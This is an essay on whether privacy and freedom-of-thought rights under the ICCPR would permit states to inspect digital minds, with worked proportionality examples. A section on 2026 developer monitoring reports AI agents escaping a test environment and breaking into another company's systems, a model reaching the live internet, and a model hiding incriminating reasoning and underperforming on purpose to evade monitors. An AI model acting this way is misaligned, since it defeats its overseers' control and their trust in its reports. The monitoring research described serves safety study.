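# Inspecting digital minds: the qualified right to privacy or absolute freedom of thought

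## The two rights and what it means to inspect a digital mind

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer instead of in a brain. People disagree about whether any exist yet. If one did, anyone with full access to the computer might be able to read its beliefs and plans, which nobody can do to a human except crudely and in part. Two rights in human rights law bear on this kind of inspection. The right to privacy lets a state interfere when it has a lawful and proportionate reason, but the right to freedom of thought, as usually understood, allows no interference with inner thought, however good the reason. If digital minds had human rights, a government's power to inspect them could depend on which right applies.

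Inspection here means obtaining information about a digital mind's internal states without its free consent. A digital person is a digital mind assumed, for the sake of argument, to have human rights.

### What the Covenant protects

Both rules are in the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty that took effect in 1976 and binds the states that have joined it. The Human Rights Committee, a group of eighteen experts, monitors how those states apply the treaty and publishes its interpretations of particular articles as "general comments". Courts take these comments seriously but need not follow them.

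Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence" and unlawful attacks on a person's honour and reputation, and it entitles everyone to the law's protection against both. Because the article forbids only arbitrary or unlawful interference, privacy is a qualified right, one that a state may interfere with on conditions. The article does not list acceptable purposes. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Right to Mental Privacy*, say that interference must have a non-arbitrary basis in domestic law and be necessary for and proportionate to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing crime. They also argue that the general right to privacy already covers mental privacy, which they understand as a right not to reveal unexpressed mental states.

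The first paragraph of Article 18 gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, which includes having or adopting a religion or belief and manifesting it in "worship, observance, practice and teaching". The second paragraph forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt the religion or belief of their choice. Only the third paragraph allows limits, and only on the freedom to manifest religion or beliefs. The Covenant has no matching clause for thought itself. Any limit on manifesting religion or beliefs must be prescribed by law and necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the fundamental rights and freedoms of others.

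The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) confirms that this gap is deliberate and that Article 18 permits no limitations "whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience, or on the freedom to have a religion or belief. The Committee also reads the third paragraph strictly, so a state may restrict even outward religious practice only on the grounds listed there. The Committee gives national security as an example of a ground that is not listed. A government worried about weapons could therefore cite public safety against a religious practice, but not national security as such.

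Lawyers call the inner sphere of thought, conscience and belief, before anyone expresses it or acts on it, the forum internum. The forum externum is the outward sphere, where people manifest their beliefs and the law may limit what they do. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, describe absolute protection of the inner sphere as the dominant current understanding, and they find support for it in the Covenant's drafting records and the Committee's work. On their account, the right protects people from being forced to reveal their thoughts, being punished for them, and having them impermissibly altered. They add that the right remains poorly defined, and that neither law nor science has an agreed meaning for "thought". This gap is serious because the right admits no exceptions, so protection depends entirely on what counts as thought.

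Article 19(1) gives everyone "the right to hold opinions without interference." The UN Human Rights Committee considers this right as unconditional as freedom of thought. The rest of Article 19 concerns expression, which states may restrict for national security and other reasons. Ligthart and colleagues note that an opinion usually means a value judgement, which makes it one kind of thought. Both articles would cover a digital person's unspoken view that its government deserves to fall.

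### Absolute and non-derogable

Absolute rights are easily confused with non-derogable ones. A right is absolute if nothing can justify interfering with it, and non-derogable if a state may not suspend it even in a declared public emergency. Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state set aside some of its obligations when an emergency "threatens the life of the nation" and the state has officially proclaimed it, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Article 4(2) lists the provisions that a state may not suspend even then, including the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, and Article 18.

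The list covers the whole of Article 18, including the freedom to manifest a religion, which the article's third paragraph expressly allows states to limit. So a right can be non-derogable without being absolute. For example, police may stop a religious procession because a bridge on its route could collapse, but the state must satisfy the third paragraph whether or not there is an emergency. The state may never declare that Article 18 has stopped applying. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) uses this feature of Article 18 to show that "the permissibility of restrictions is independent of the issue of derogability".

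There is also a mismatch in the opposite direction, because no one may limit the right to hold opinions, yet Article 19, which protects it, is not on Article 4(2)'s list of rights that states may never suspend. This omission does not prove that a state could suspend the right, because the UN Human Rights Committee holds that unlisted articles also contain elements that states cannot lawfully suspend.

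| Provision | What it protects | Limits in ordinary times | On the Article 4(2) list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17 | Privacy, family, home, correspondence | Yes, if neither arbitrary nor unlawful | No |
| Article 18, inner sphere | Having thoughts, conscience and beliefs | None | Yes |
| Article 18, outward sphere | Manifesting religion or belief | Yes, on the grounds in Article 18(3) | Yes |
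| Article 19(1) | Holding opinions | None | No |

An authority that inspects minds under Article 17 can rely on ordinary limitation or emergency suspension. Neither is available against the inner sphere of Article 18. The UN Human Rights Committee says Article 18 cannot be suspended because suspending it "can never become necessary" in an emergency. That reason seems a little odd for digital minds, since the Committee was writing in 2001 about minds whose unexpressed plans no government could read.

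### Ways of reading a digital mind

An inspector can draw on more kinds of evidence about a digital mind than about a human one. Ordinary logs can show which programs a system ran, how much computing power it used, and whom it contacted. Inspectors can also examine activations, the numbers that pass through a neural network while it works, which researchers try to translate into terms a human can understand. Many current AI models also write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and a person or another program can read it directly.

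The most ambitious version of the project is thought logging, which the philosopher David Chalmers proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A thought-logging system would take the computational facts about an AI as input and produce a running list of the AI's beliefs, goals, probabilities and similar states. In his toy example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, held with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, then the move itself.

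Each entry has to record a whole proposition and the system's attitude to it, because a list of active concepts would be misleading. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters because a system may believe that a war has broken out, want one to break out, or suppose one in order to reason about it. Anyone searching for weapons plans needs these details, because a digital person that works on vaccines will often think about dangerous pathogens without planning to make a weapon.

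Existing tools fall well short of such a log in different ways. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a particular piece of information in a network's activations. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers could decode from its activations which squares held black tiles and which held white. When they altered the activations to represent a white tile instead of a black one, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. This is fairly good evidence that the network was using the information and that the probe had not merely found a correlation. But a standard probe needs separate training for each proposition, with examples for which researchers already know the truth, so they can only use it to detect information they thought to look for. And while probes can find belief-like states, there is no obvious way to extend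 them to goals.

Sparse auto-encoders are networks that re-describe a model's activity using a very large number of units, few of them active at once, without anyone specifying beforehand what to look for. They have a different weakness in that their units mostly correspond to concepts, which again makes it hard to tell "kill humans" from its opposite. In the best-known case, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest auto-encoder had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half the units seemed interpretable. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, but other bridges could activate it too.

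Chalmers thinks a machine's thoughts would be easier to log than a person's. Nobody knows enough about a human brain to log its thoughts, whereas the engineers of an AI system can know almost everything about the computation it performs. He distinguishes occurrent states, which are active now and show up in a network's activations, from dispositional states, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a network would store in its weights (the fixed numbers that training produces). Engineers could look for both kinds, but a complete log is impossible because a system that believes one thing arguably believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it. A logger might instead record only active judgements, record only the most significant states, or search for every state that meets some criterion. In 2025 Chalmers saw no broad and reliable technique for any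 of these kinds of logging, and he warned that a sophisticated AI system could find many ways to evade them.

Chalmers ends with a short discussion of ethics. He writes that logging a human's thoughts without consent would violate privacy rights, and that logging an AI system's thoughts can affect the privacy of its human user, much as monitoring private conversations or a journal would. Few people think current AI systems have any privacy rights of their own, but conscious and fully rational systems may exist one day and may then have rights similar to ours. At that point, he thinks, violations of their privacy "will have to be weighed against possible benefits to humans", such as preventing harm. This treats privacy as a qualified right. He does not discuss freedom of thought, which as an absolute right would not allow such weighing.

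### What developers monitor in 2026

AI companies already inspect their models at scale, but they do so for safety and don't suggest that the models have rights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, describes monitoring the full record of all the model's work inside the company, including its chains of thought. OpenAI also monitors for misaligned behaviour (conduct at odds with what its developers intend) whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

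According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system starts with probes that look for patterns in the model's activations. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a human needs to step in. OpenAI tested this by replaying the recorded activity of agents that had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In the replay, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In a separate incident in September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better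 evidence that the monitoring works, because the replay was OpenAI's test of its own safeguards on an incident it already knew about.

The chain of thought is the most convenient part of a model's reasoning to inspect because it is in plain language. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, on hard enough tasks, models of the current design have to use this text as working memory, so some of their real reasoning must appear in it. They also warn that the text is an incomplete record and can look benign while harmful reasoning stays in the activations.

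Over the past year, developers have become less confident that they can monitor models by reading their chains of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* called the models' weak control over their written reasoning reassuring. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In November, Jeffrey G. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*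 They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

A monitor can miss more violations when it also reads a model's reasoning. Exame reported in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model check records in which another had committed violations in a simulation. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not disclosed how many records the comparison covered or why the checker did worse, and reading the reasoning helped in other tests, so the figure is more a reason for caution than a general result.

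If written reasoning becomes less trustworthy, an inspector who needs a reliable answer has reason to turn to the activations, and so to examine what a mind has never expressed instead of what it has written down. Either way, the legal status of the chain of thought is unclear, because it is more like muttering over a problem or writing in a private notebook than like silent thought or speech to someone else.

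### Could a digital person be "everyone"?

Current AI systems hold none of the Covenant's rights. Whether a future digital mind could hold them depends first on the treaty's wording, and some of that wording supports the idea. Article 17 protects "no one" from interference, and Articles 18 and 19 give their freedoms to "everyone". None of these words names a species. Under Article 2, states owe the rights to "all individuals" within their territory and jurisdiction, without distinction on a list of grounds that ends with "other status". But Article 6 gives the right to life to "every human being". A lawyer for a digital person would argue that the drafters wrote "human being" when they meant it, and deliberately chose wider words for privacy and thought.

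This argument is clever but probably too weak. The preamble attributes the rights to "all members of the human family" and derives them from "the inherent dignity of the human person". Lawyers ordinarily read a treaty's articles in the light of its preamble, so "everyone" most naturally means every human, and the change of phrase in Article 6 looks like a matter of style. The phrase "other status" doesn't help a digital person much either, since it appears in a ban on discrimination between individuals, which leaves open who counts as an individual. Article 16's right to "recognition everywhere as a person before the law" looks more promising, but it also belongs to "everyone", so a digital person would already have to count as part of "everyone" to claim it.

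A court could also treat a human rights treaty as a "living instrument", which judges should interpret in light of present-day conditions, including new technology. Ligthart and colleagues trace this approach to the European Court of Human Rights and note that the UN Human Rights Committee has now referred to it too. They discuss it as a way to protect people against new intrusions such as brain-reading. Using it to extend rights to new kinds of holders would be a much larger step. That step might be easier for a mind that engineers had copied from a human brain than for one they had trained from scratch, because the copy could at least claim a human origin. For other digital minds, a new treaty would be a safer basis than a broad interpretation of an existing one.

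The rest of the argument assumes that the law has taken this step, by whatever means, and that digital persons count as "everyone" under Articles 17, 18 and 19 on the same terms as humans.

### Ten million digital persons

Suppose a state has 10 million digital persons within its jurisdiction. A public oversight authority must find plans to build weapons that could kill many people, before anyone carries them out. It checks all 10 million without asking for their consent, whether or not it has grounds to suspect them. Because the authority is part of the state, the Covenant binds it directly. If a private company monitored its own systems, we would also have to ask what the state must do to restrain the company.

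The authority could collect logs of how much processing each digital person uses and when, which programs it runs, and which outside services it contacts. Nobody would decode its internal states, so an official would have to infer its intentions from patterns in the logs, much as a detective does with telephone bills.

Or it could run an intent classifier, an automated program that examines each digital person's activations and reports whether a dangerous plan is present. The closest current tool is the activation probe. Officials would see only the result, but the program must still process the internal states of everyone it clears.

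The last possibility is a full readout. A decoder turns the digital person's internal states into a written account of its beliefs and plans, similar to Chalmers's thought log, and an official reads it. Any weapons plan should appear in the account, along with whatever else the digital person believes and intends.

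## How the right to privacy would judge inspection

A court applying Article 17 to the authority's inspections would decide whether they interfere with privacy, then whether the interference is lawful, and finally whether it is arbitrary. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988), an interference is unlawful unless a law provides for it and that law complies with the Covenant. A lawful interference can still be arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the particular circumstances. The Committee accepts that privacy is "necessarily relative", since everyone lives in society, but it thinks authorities should only be able to demand private information that is essential to society's interests.

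### Interference starts with collection

A digital person would have little trouble showing an interference with its privacy. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee considered two sections of Tasmania's criminal code that banned sexual contact between men, even between consenting adults in private. Nobody had enforced them for about a decade, but Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights activist, complained that they still threatened him. The Committee agreed that the laws interfered with his privacy just by staying in force, because a policy of not prosecuting did not rule out future prosecutions. By the same reasoning, a digital person could challenge a statute that allowed full readouts of its mind even if no official had yet carried one out.

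The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) takes a similar view of data. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014) concludes that collecting and keeping communications data interferes with privacy whether or not anyone later looks at it, and that the government must then show that the interference is neither arbitrary nor unlawful. OHCHR's second report of that title (2018) adds that generating and collecting data about someone's life already affects their privacy, because they lose some control over the information. Examination by an algorithm or a human also affects privacy. Neither report binds a court, but on this view the intent classifier interferes with the privacy of all 10 million digital persons, including the ones it clears. The government can still argue that the interference is slight for those cleared, because no official sees anything about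 them.

The usage records would count too. Governments have sometimes argued that data about a communication, such as who called whom and when, is harmless if nobody listens to the call. OHCHR rejected this in 2014, because such records, taken together, can reveal more about a person's habits and relationships than the content of a call would. A digital person's usage records might reveal even more, since a log of how hard its processors are working also shows when it is thinking hard.

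OHCHR's wording fits digital persons awkwardly in one respect. Unlike a human, whose thoughts leave no readable record unless someone makes one, a digital mind can't run without producing data about itself on somebody's hardware. If generating personal data were enough to interfere with privacy, running a digital person would always interfere with its privacy, which can't be right. It would be more sensible to say that interference starts when someone copies, keeps or analyses the data for a purpose other than running the mind. A law that made hosting companies save everyone's activations in case the authority wanted them later would then be an interference. In 2014, OHCHR considered comparable laws that make telephone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications for possible use by the police, and thought them neither necessary nor proportionate.

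### Whether a law can describe the inspection

To be lawful, an inspection needs a public law precise enough for people to foresee how it will affect them. According to OHCHR's 2014 report, the law should specify whom the authorities may watch, for how long, who authorises it, and how they may use and store what they collect. Secret rules and secret judicial interpretations of public rules don't qualify as law. OHCHR said in 2018 that a vague reference to national security isn't clear enough.

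Legislators could write such a law for usage records fairly easily. It would specify which logs it covers, how long the authority may keep them, and which officials may search them. A law for the intent classifier would be harder to write. A statute can define a dangerous plan in words, but in practice the boundary depends on the examples engineers used to train the classifier and the score at which it raises a flag. Publishing these details would help plotters avoid detection, but keeping them secret would prevent people from knowing what kind of thinking will be flagged. The best available compromise is probably to publish the definition and the measured error rates, and to let independent examiners see the rest.

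A precise law is supposed to give people the chance to adjust their conduct, but even a fully published classifier would not do that. Andrew (2025), in *Neurotechnologies Developments*, points out that many human neural signals are involuntary, so people may be unable to control what a device collects from them. A digital person may have no more control over its activations. Although it can stop using a suspicious service, it can't work on vaccines without thinking about pathogens.

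General Comment 16 also requires the designated authority to decide on interferences case by case. The authority in the example makes a single decision to scan 10 million digital persons, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. A full readout, the most intrusive kind of inspection, could meet it more easily if a judge considered each digital person separately.

### How proportionality entered Article 17

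In Toonen's case, Tasmania's government argued that because Article 17 does not list acceptable purposes, each state could decide moral questions for itself. It also claimed that the ban helped prevent the spread of HIV. Australia's federal government disagreed and conceded that the laws were arbitrary.

The UN Human Rights Committee filled the gap with the word "reasonable" from its own general comment, which it interpreted as requiring an interference to be "proportional to the end sought" and necessary in the circumstances of the case. Tasmania's laws failed this test. Nobody had shown any link between criminalising gay sex and controlling HIV, and the federal government said that such laws tended to drive people at risk of infection underground. As for morals, the rest of Australia had repealed its equivalent laws, and Tasmania didn't enforce its own, which suggested that it didn't consider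 them essential. The Committee decided that repealing Tasmania's laws would be an effective remedy.

One member, Bertil Wennergren, wrote separately and gave more weight to Article 17's lack of a list of permitted grounds for interference. In his view, a state is in principle free to interfere with privacy by law on any ground it likes, but Tasmania had violated Article 17 because its laws discriminated. The majority's approach is better for digital persons, since a scan of all 10 million might be excessive without discriminating against any of them. But the lack of a list also helps the government, because it can give national security as its reason for searching minds for weapons plans.

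Ten years later, in *Antonius Cornelis Van Hulst v. Netherlands* (2004), the UN Human Rights Committee applied this test to wiretapping. Read literally, General Comment 16 requires states to prohibit all wiretaps and surveillance, but the Committee has not gone that far. Van Hulst's lawyer was himself a criminal suspect. Dutch police tapped the lawyer's calls, including some with Van Hulst, and used what they heard to investigate Van Hulst and tap his own line. A court convicted him of fraud, extortion and other offences. He complained to the Committee that the police should never have listened to his conversations with his lawyer and should have destroyed the recordings immediately.

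The Committee found no violation. Dutch law set out when the police could tap a telephone and required written authorisation from an investigating judge. The Committee accepted the Dutch courts' interpretation of that law, which suggests it won't examine very strictly whether an interference follows domestic rules. On proportionality, it weighed the confidentiality of talks between lawyer and client against the state's need to investigate crime. The decisive factor seems to have been that the trial court had separated the calls in which the lawyer acted as a lawyer from those in which he was a suspect, and had removed the first group from the evidence.

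Van Hulst's case shows that a state may listen to very private conversations, but the Dutch police had a named suspect and a judge's order for each tap. The authority in the example is dealing with 10 million digital persons and suspects almost none of them.

### Twenty plotters among ten million

OHCHR divides the proportionality test into steps: a measure must serve a legitimate aim, have some chance of achieving it, be the least intrusive option available, and harm privacy only in proportion to the aim. It also must not destroy the essence of privacy. Preventing mass killing is plainly a legitimate aim, but whether an inspection has any chance of achieving it depends on the technology. For human brains, the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee judged in *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) that most devices were still experimental and could not decode people's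 thoughts accurately. An authority relying on such a device would fail the test at the second step, before anyone weighed the harm to privacy against the aim.

A decoder that works well can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of the 10 million digital persons are plotting to build a weapon, and that the intent classifier catches 95% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would catch 19 of the 20 plotters, but it would also flag about 10,000 digital persons who are not plotting. Only about one in 527 of those flagged would be a plotter.

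The classifier in this example is very good. A flag makes it about 950 times more likely that a given digital person is plotting. Most flags are still wrong, but only because just one in 500,000 digital persons is plotting. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about two innocent digital persons in a million, instead of one in a thousand.

The classifier would probably wrongly flag some digital persons more often than others. A digital person that designs vaccines, or writes thrillers about terrorists, will have more activations that resemble a weapons plan than one that translates contracts. If the authority ran the classifier every week, it might flag many of the same innocent digital persons each time. OHCHR says that any limit on privacy must also respect the ban on discrimination, so the authority would need to check which digital persons it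 wrongly flags, as well as how many.

In 2018 OHCHR said that surveillance must rest on reasonable suspicion. It didn't set a percentage, but for an ordinary crime a one-in-527 chance would be far too low to justify reading somebody's mind in full. A chance that low might justify a closer look at that digital person's usage records, which is a good reason not to let a flag automatically trigger a full readout.

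The authority could also use those records first, to choose whom to inspect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it picks the 100,000 digital persons whose logs look most suspicious, perhaps because they have used services that make DNA to order. Suppose also that this group includes 16 of the 20 plotters. The authority then runs the classifier on this group alone, with the same error rates.

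| Design | Minds scanned | Flagged at the end | Plotters among them | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on everyone | 10,000,000 | 10,019 | 19 (0.19%) | 1 |
| Usage records only | 0 | 100,000 | 16 (0.016%) | 4 |
| Usage records, then classifier | 100,000 | about 115 | about 15 (13%) | about 5 |

If the authority checks logs first, it avoids scanning 9.9 million minds and falsely flagging about 9,900 innocent digital persons, but it misses four more plotters. It still has to collect everyone's logs. The table also makes this design look slightly better than it is, because the classifier is more likely to flag innocent digital persons with suspicious logs than other innocent ones.

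OHCHR's 2014 report, adopting the Committee's phrase, calls for the least intrusive instrument "amongst those which might achieve the desired result", so the choice of design depends on how that result is defined. If the desired result is a large reduction in the risk, using the records first achieves it, and scanning everyone is unnecessary. If the desired result is to find as many plotters as possible, only a scan of everyone will do. A court that lets the government define its aim in this second way has already accepted most of the government's case, so it should scrutinize the definition of the aim as closely as the classifier.

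### Whether scanning everyone can ever be proportionate

Suppose the court accepts that only a scan of everyone will do. OHCHR's reports differ on whether that scan could be permissible. The 2014 report says that mass surveillance programmes "may" be arbitrary even when they have a legitimate aim and a clear legal basis. A government can't justify one merely by showing that it finds needles in a haystack. It must consider "the impact of the measures on the haystack, relative to the harm threatened". A civil-society statement published by Human Rights Watch quotes this passage but goes further, calling mass surveillance inherently disproportionate. The 2018 report also goes further, endorsing the view that indiscriminate mass surveillance is never permissible because nobody can assess whether it is necessary and proportionate for each individual.

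This last argument applies to the classifier, since nobody considers a digital person's case before scanning it. But OHCHR was discussing secret programmes that collect, store and analyse everyone's communications. A classifier that works under a public law, keeps nothing about those it clears and shows officials only a flag would have less impact on those it scans. The 2014 formula seems the better guide because it takes these differences into account. A full readout of all 10 million would be much harder to defend under either report, as officials would learn the beliefs and plans of 9,999,980 digital persons who had done nothing.

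### Authorisation, deletion and remedy

Because of the false alarms, what the authority does after a flag is very important. OHCHR wants an independent body, preferably a court, to authorise surveillance in advance, and only on clear evidence of a sufficient threat. It also recommends that a separate body supervise the surveillance once it has begun. If one full-time judge spent an hour on each flag, 10,019 flags would take roughly five years and 115 would take three weeks. OHCHR warned in 2014 that judges in several countries had ended up rubber-stamping surveillance requests, and a judge with 10,019 files that are nearly all false alarms would be under strong pressure to do the same.

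Prior authorisation works better for a readout than for the scan, because a judge can examine a particular digital person's flag and usage records before approving a readout. A judge asked to authorise the scan would have no individual case to examine and could only approve the programme as a whole.

General Comment 16 gives people the right to find out what data the authorities hold about them, and to ask for data to be corrected or deleted if it is wrong or was gathered illegally. After a scan, the authority could delete its copies of a cleared digital person's activations within seconds. But immediate deletion might harm a digital person that it flags by mistake, who may need the record to prove the mistake. In Van Hulst's case, which raised a similar problem, the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that the Dutch authorities could keep the recordings, separately from the case file, so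 that the defence could inspect them. The authority could reasonably store the records of flagged digital people in the same way and give their lawyers access.

The right to correct false entries is harder to apply. A bank customer can challenge a wrong record by producing a receipt. But if a decoder indicates that a digital person intends to poison a reservoir and the person denies it, the authority may trust its decoder more than the denial. The right would then offer very little protection unless independent experts could test the decoder on that particular mind.

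A full readout also reveals things nobody was looking for, such as tax fraud, an affair or contempt for the government. OHCHR criticises laws that let authorities collect data for one purpose and use it for another, because a search that is proportionate for one aim may not be for another. Andrew's brief mentions the danger that governments could use neural monitoring to detect dissent. Van Hulst's case offers little reassurance, since the police first learned about him while listening to someone else and the Committee did not object. A statute on mind inspection would therefore need its own rule that officials may use a readout only against weapons plots.

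Digital persons would also need an effective remedy. They can't complain about an inspection they know nothing about, so OHCHR recommends telling people afterwards that they were under surveillance. Toonen's case helps those who can't prove that anyone inspected them, because he succeeded even though he had not been prosecuted. A court could order the authority to stop an unlawful programme and delete its files, but officials could still remember what they had read.

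### What a large enough danger can justify

All these protections depend on a comparison with the danger, and a large enough danger can outweigh any loss of privacy, unless a court finds that the inspection destroys the essence of privacy. Suppose that each plotter, if left alone, has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people. The 19 plotters whom the classifier catches would kill 19,000 people on average. To find them among the 10,019 minds flagged, the authority might want a full readout of every one, which would expose about 10,000 innocent minds. Courts don't treat proportionality as arithmetic, but few judges would refuse. A one-in-527 chance of guilt would be far too weak to justify such a readout in a fraud case, but it could be enough when the alternative is thousands of deaths.

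Now suppose the chance of success is 10%. The one plotter that the classifier missed would kill 10,000 people on average, and the government could argue for reading all 10 million minds to find it. A court could answer that the estimate is speculative, or that the authority should improve its classifier first, but neither answer would mean that the readout is wrong in principle.

Existing practice supports the government to some extent. OHCHR accepted in 2014 that a state with a legitimate aim and proper safeguards might be allowed "quite intrusive surveillance". In its 2018 report, the closest thing to a full readout is government hacking, in which officials secretly enter someone's device and can see everything on it. OHCHR doesn't rule hacking out, but it calls for extreme caution and would confine hacking to exceptional cases, the most serious crimes or threats, and specific targets,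 with a judge involved. Ligthart and colleagues reason similarly about human brains. They note that states may already oblige witnesses to reveal in court what they remember about a crime, and conclude that the right to privacy is unlikely to prohibit every use of brain-reading without consent to prevent crime.

The comparison with witnesses is helpful but limited. A witness answers particular questions and can stay silent about everything else, or lie and risk punishment. A digital person whose mind is read out in full can't withhold anything or lie. This makes the interference more serious under Article 17, so the government needs a stronger justification, though it may have one.

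### Suspension in an emergency

A state may be able to avoid the ordinary test by suspending the right to privacy in a declared emergency, because Article 4(2) doesn't include Article 17 among the rights that can't be suspended. It might then drop individual authorisation and read every digital person's mind at once. Article 4's ban on discrimination covers only race, colour, sex, language, religion and social origin. It doesn't include "other status", so on its face it doesn't stop a government from suspending privacy for digital persons alone.

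But the emergency must strictly require suspending the right to privacy, which is a demanding test. The Committee's general comment on emergencies treats this as a proportionality requirement that applies to how long the measures last, what area they cover and how far they go. The government would first have to explain why the ordinary limits on privacy were not enough, which would be difficult because those limits already permit intrusive searches against grave dangers. It would then have to justify each measure separately. An emergency that required a scan of one city's data centres for a month would not justify full readouts across the country for a year.

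This is a good legal answer but less reassuring in practice, because courts and the Committee are likely to rule on an emergency only after it has passed, when officials have already read the minds. The better protection may be that suspension is supposed to be temporary. The danger in the example is permanent, since some digital persons might plot for as long as they can design weapons. A government that wanted to scan all digital persons indefinitely would therefore have to defend the scan under the ordinary Article 17 test.

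## How freedom of thought would judge inspection

Lawyers for the digital persons would rather rely on Article 18, because it gives a court nothing to weigh. Their argument has three premises:

1. A state may never limit the forum internum.
2. Obtaining a person's thoughts without consent interferes with the forum internum.
3. Inspecting a digital mind obtains its thoughts.

If all three premises are true, inspection is unlawful whatever its aim. The prospect of 19,000 deaths could justify reading about 10,000 innocent minds under Article 17, but under Article 18 it could not justify reading even one, and no judge could authorise the inspection. A government that wants to inspect anyone must therefore show that one of the premises is false. It is unlikely to refute the first, but the other two are open to serious doubt.

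### No limits on inner thought

The limits in Article 18(3) don't apply to thought. The drafters can hardly have overlooked the question, since they wrote a limitation clause and confined it to manifestation. The UN Human Rights Committee reads the article this way in its 1993 general comment, and adds that states may not restrict the freedom from coercion in Article 18(2) either. The government could reply that the Committee found a proportionality test in Article 17, even though that article doesn't list permitted limits. But the Committee got that test from the word "arbitrary", and Article 18 has no similar word.

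The drafting history also supports the first premise. The Covenant's article grew out of Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, quotes the debate over that article in *Freedom of thought* (2021). The Lebanese delegate Charles Malik spoke of protecting people's "most sacred and inviolable possessions", and the French delegate René Cassin called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights". Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, thinks the drafters meant to exempt the right from ordinary balancing against the state's interests, according to Nasseri's account of one of his lectures, in *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*.

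In the *Nordic-Baltic Statement on freedom of religion and belief* (2021), which Denmark delivered at the UN, eight Nordic and Baltic states agreed with Shaheed that the right's scope remains underdeveloped despite its "proclaimed importance and absolute nature".

The rule is much firmer in the text than in practice. Shaheed reports that by 2021 the UN Human Rights Committee had considered freedom of thought in at most one of the cases in which people claimed a violation of it, and had decided the others under different rights. So nobody knows how the Committee would apply an absolute ban when a government could point to thousands of lives at risk. Nasseri reports that Hengameh Saberi, commenting on Bublitz's lecture, doubted that calling a right absolute is enough to protect people, since courts often face several fundamental principles at once. Her point is a good reason to expect judges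 to look for an exception, but it doesn't show that the article contains one. Some scholars would add narrow exceptions to the right, thereby conceding that it has none now.

### Whether silent reading is compulsion

The government has a better answer to the second premise. The authority can run its classifier without making anyone speak or changing anyone's beliefs, and a digital person may not know that the scan has happened. Article 18(2) forbids coercion that would impair someone's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief, and an unnoticed scan doesn't seem to impair that freedom.

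The lawyers would counter with the UN Human Rights Committee's 1993 general comment, which states that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts". This gives them limited support, because revealing is something a person does, and a scan doesn't compel anyone to do anything. The Committee also bases the statement on Articles 18(2) and 17 together, without explaining what each contributes. Because Article 17 is qualified, a government could argue that only Article 18(2) gives absolute protection, that it covers religion and belief, and that other thoughts get the weaker protection of privacy.

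The legal meaning of coercion doesn't settle the matter either. Shaheed finds no single definition in human rights law. National laws generally require force, or a threat that makes the victim act against their will. The Committee also includes policies that pressure believers by restricting their access to education, medical care or jobs. All of these give people a reason to change what they believe or do, but someone who doesn't know about a scan has no such reason.

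The Covenant's drafting records do not help much either. Shaheed says they suggest that Article 18(2) also covers some forms of "psychological" influence, though not moral or intellectual persuasion. Both are ways of changing beliefs. The drafters had no need to decide whether a state may silently read a belief, because no state was able to.

The digital persons therefore have a better argument under Article 18(1), which protects freedom of thought without mentioning coercion. Shaheed lists the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts first among the right's four attributes, and he reads the Committee's sentence as implying that mental privacy is a core part of the right. He also says that changing someone's thoughts by directly altering their brain, without free and informed consent, may violate Article 18(1) even if the victim is unaware of any force or threat. If so, a state can violate the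 article without coercing anyone, and secretly reading a mind might be a violation too.

Shaheed's report is useful evidence but far from conclusive. It doesn't bind states, and Shaheed calls the four attributes only "possible" and asks the UN to clarify the right further. Ligthart and colleagues, who include Bublitz, list the same protection against forced disclosure but warn against simply assuming that freedom of thought covers mental privacy. They think absolute protection for a privacy interest needs a compelling justification.

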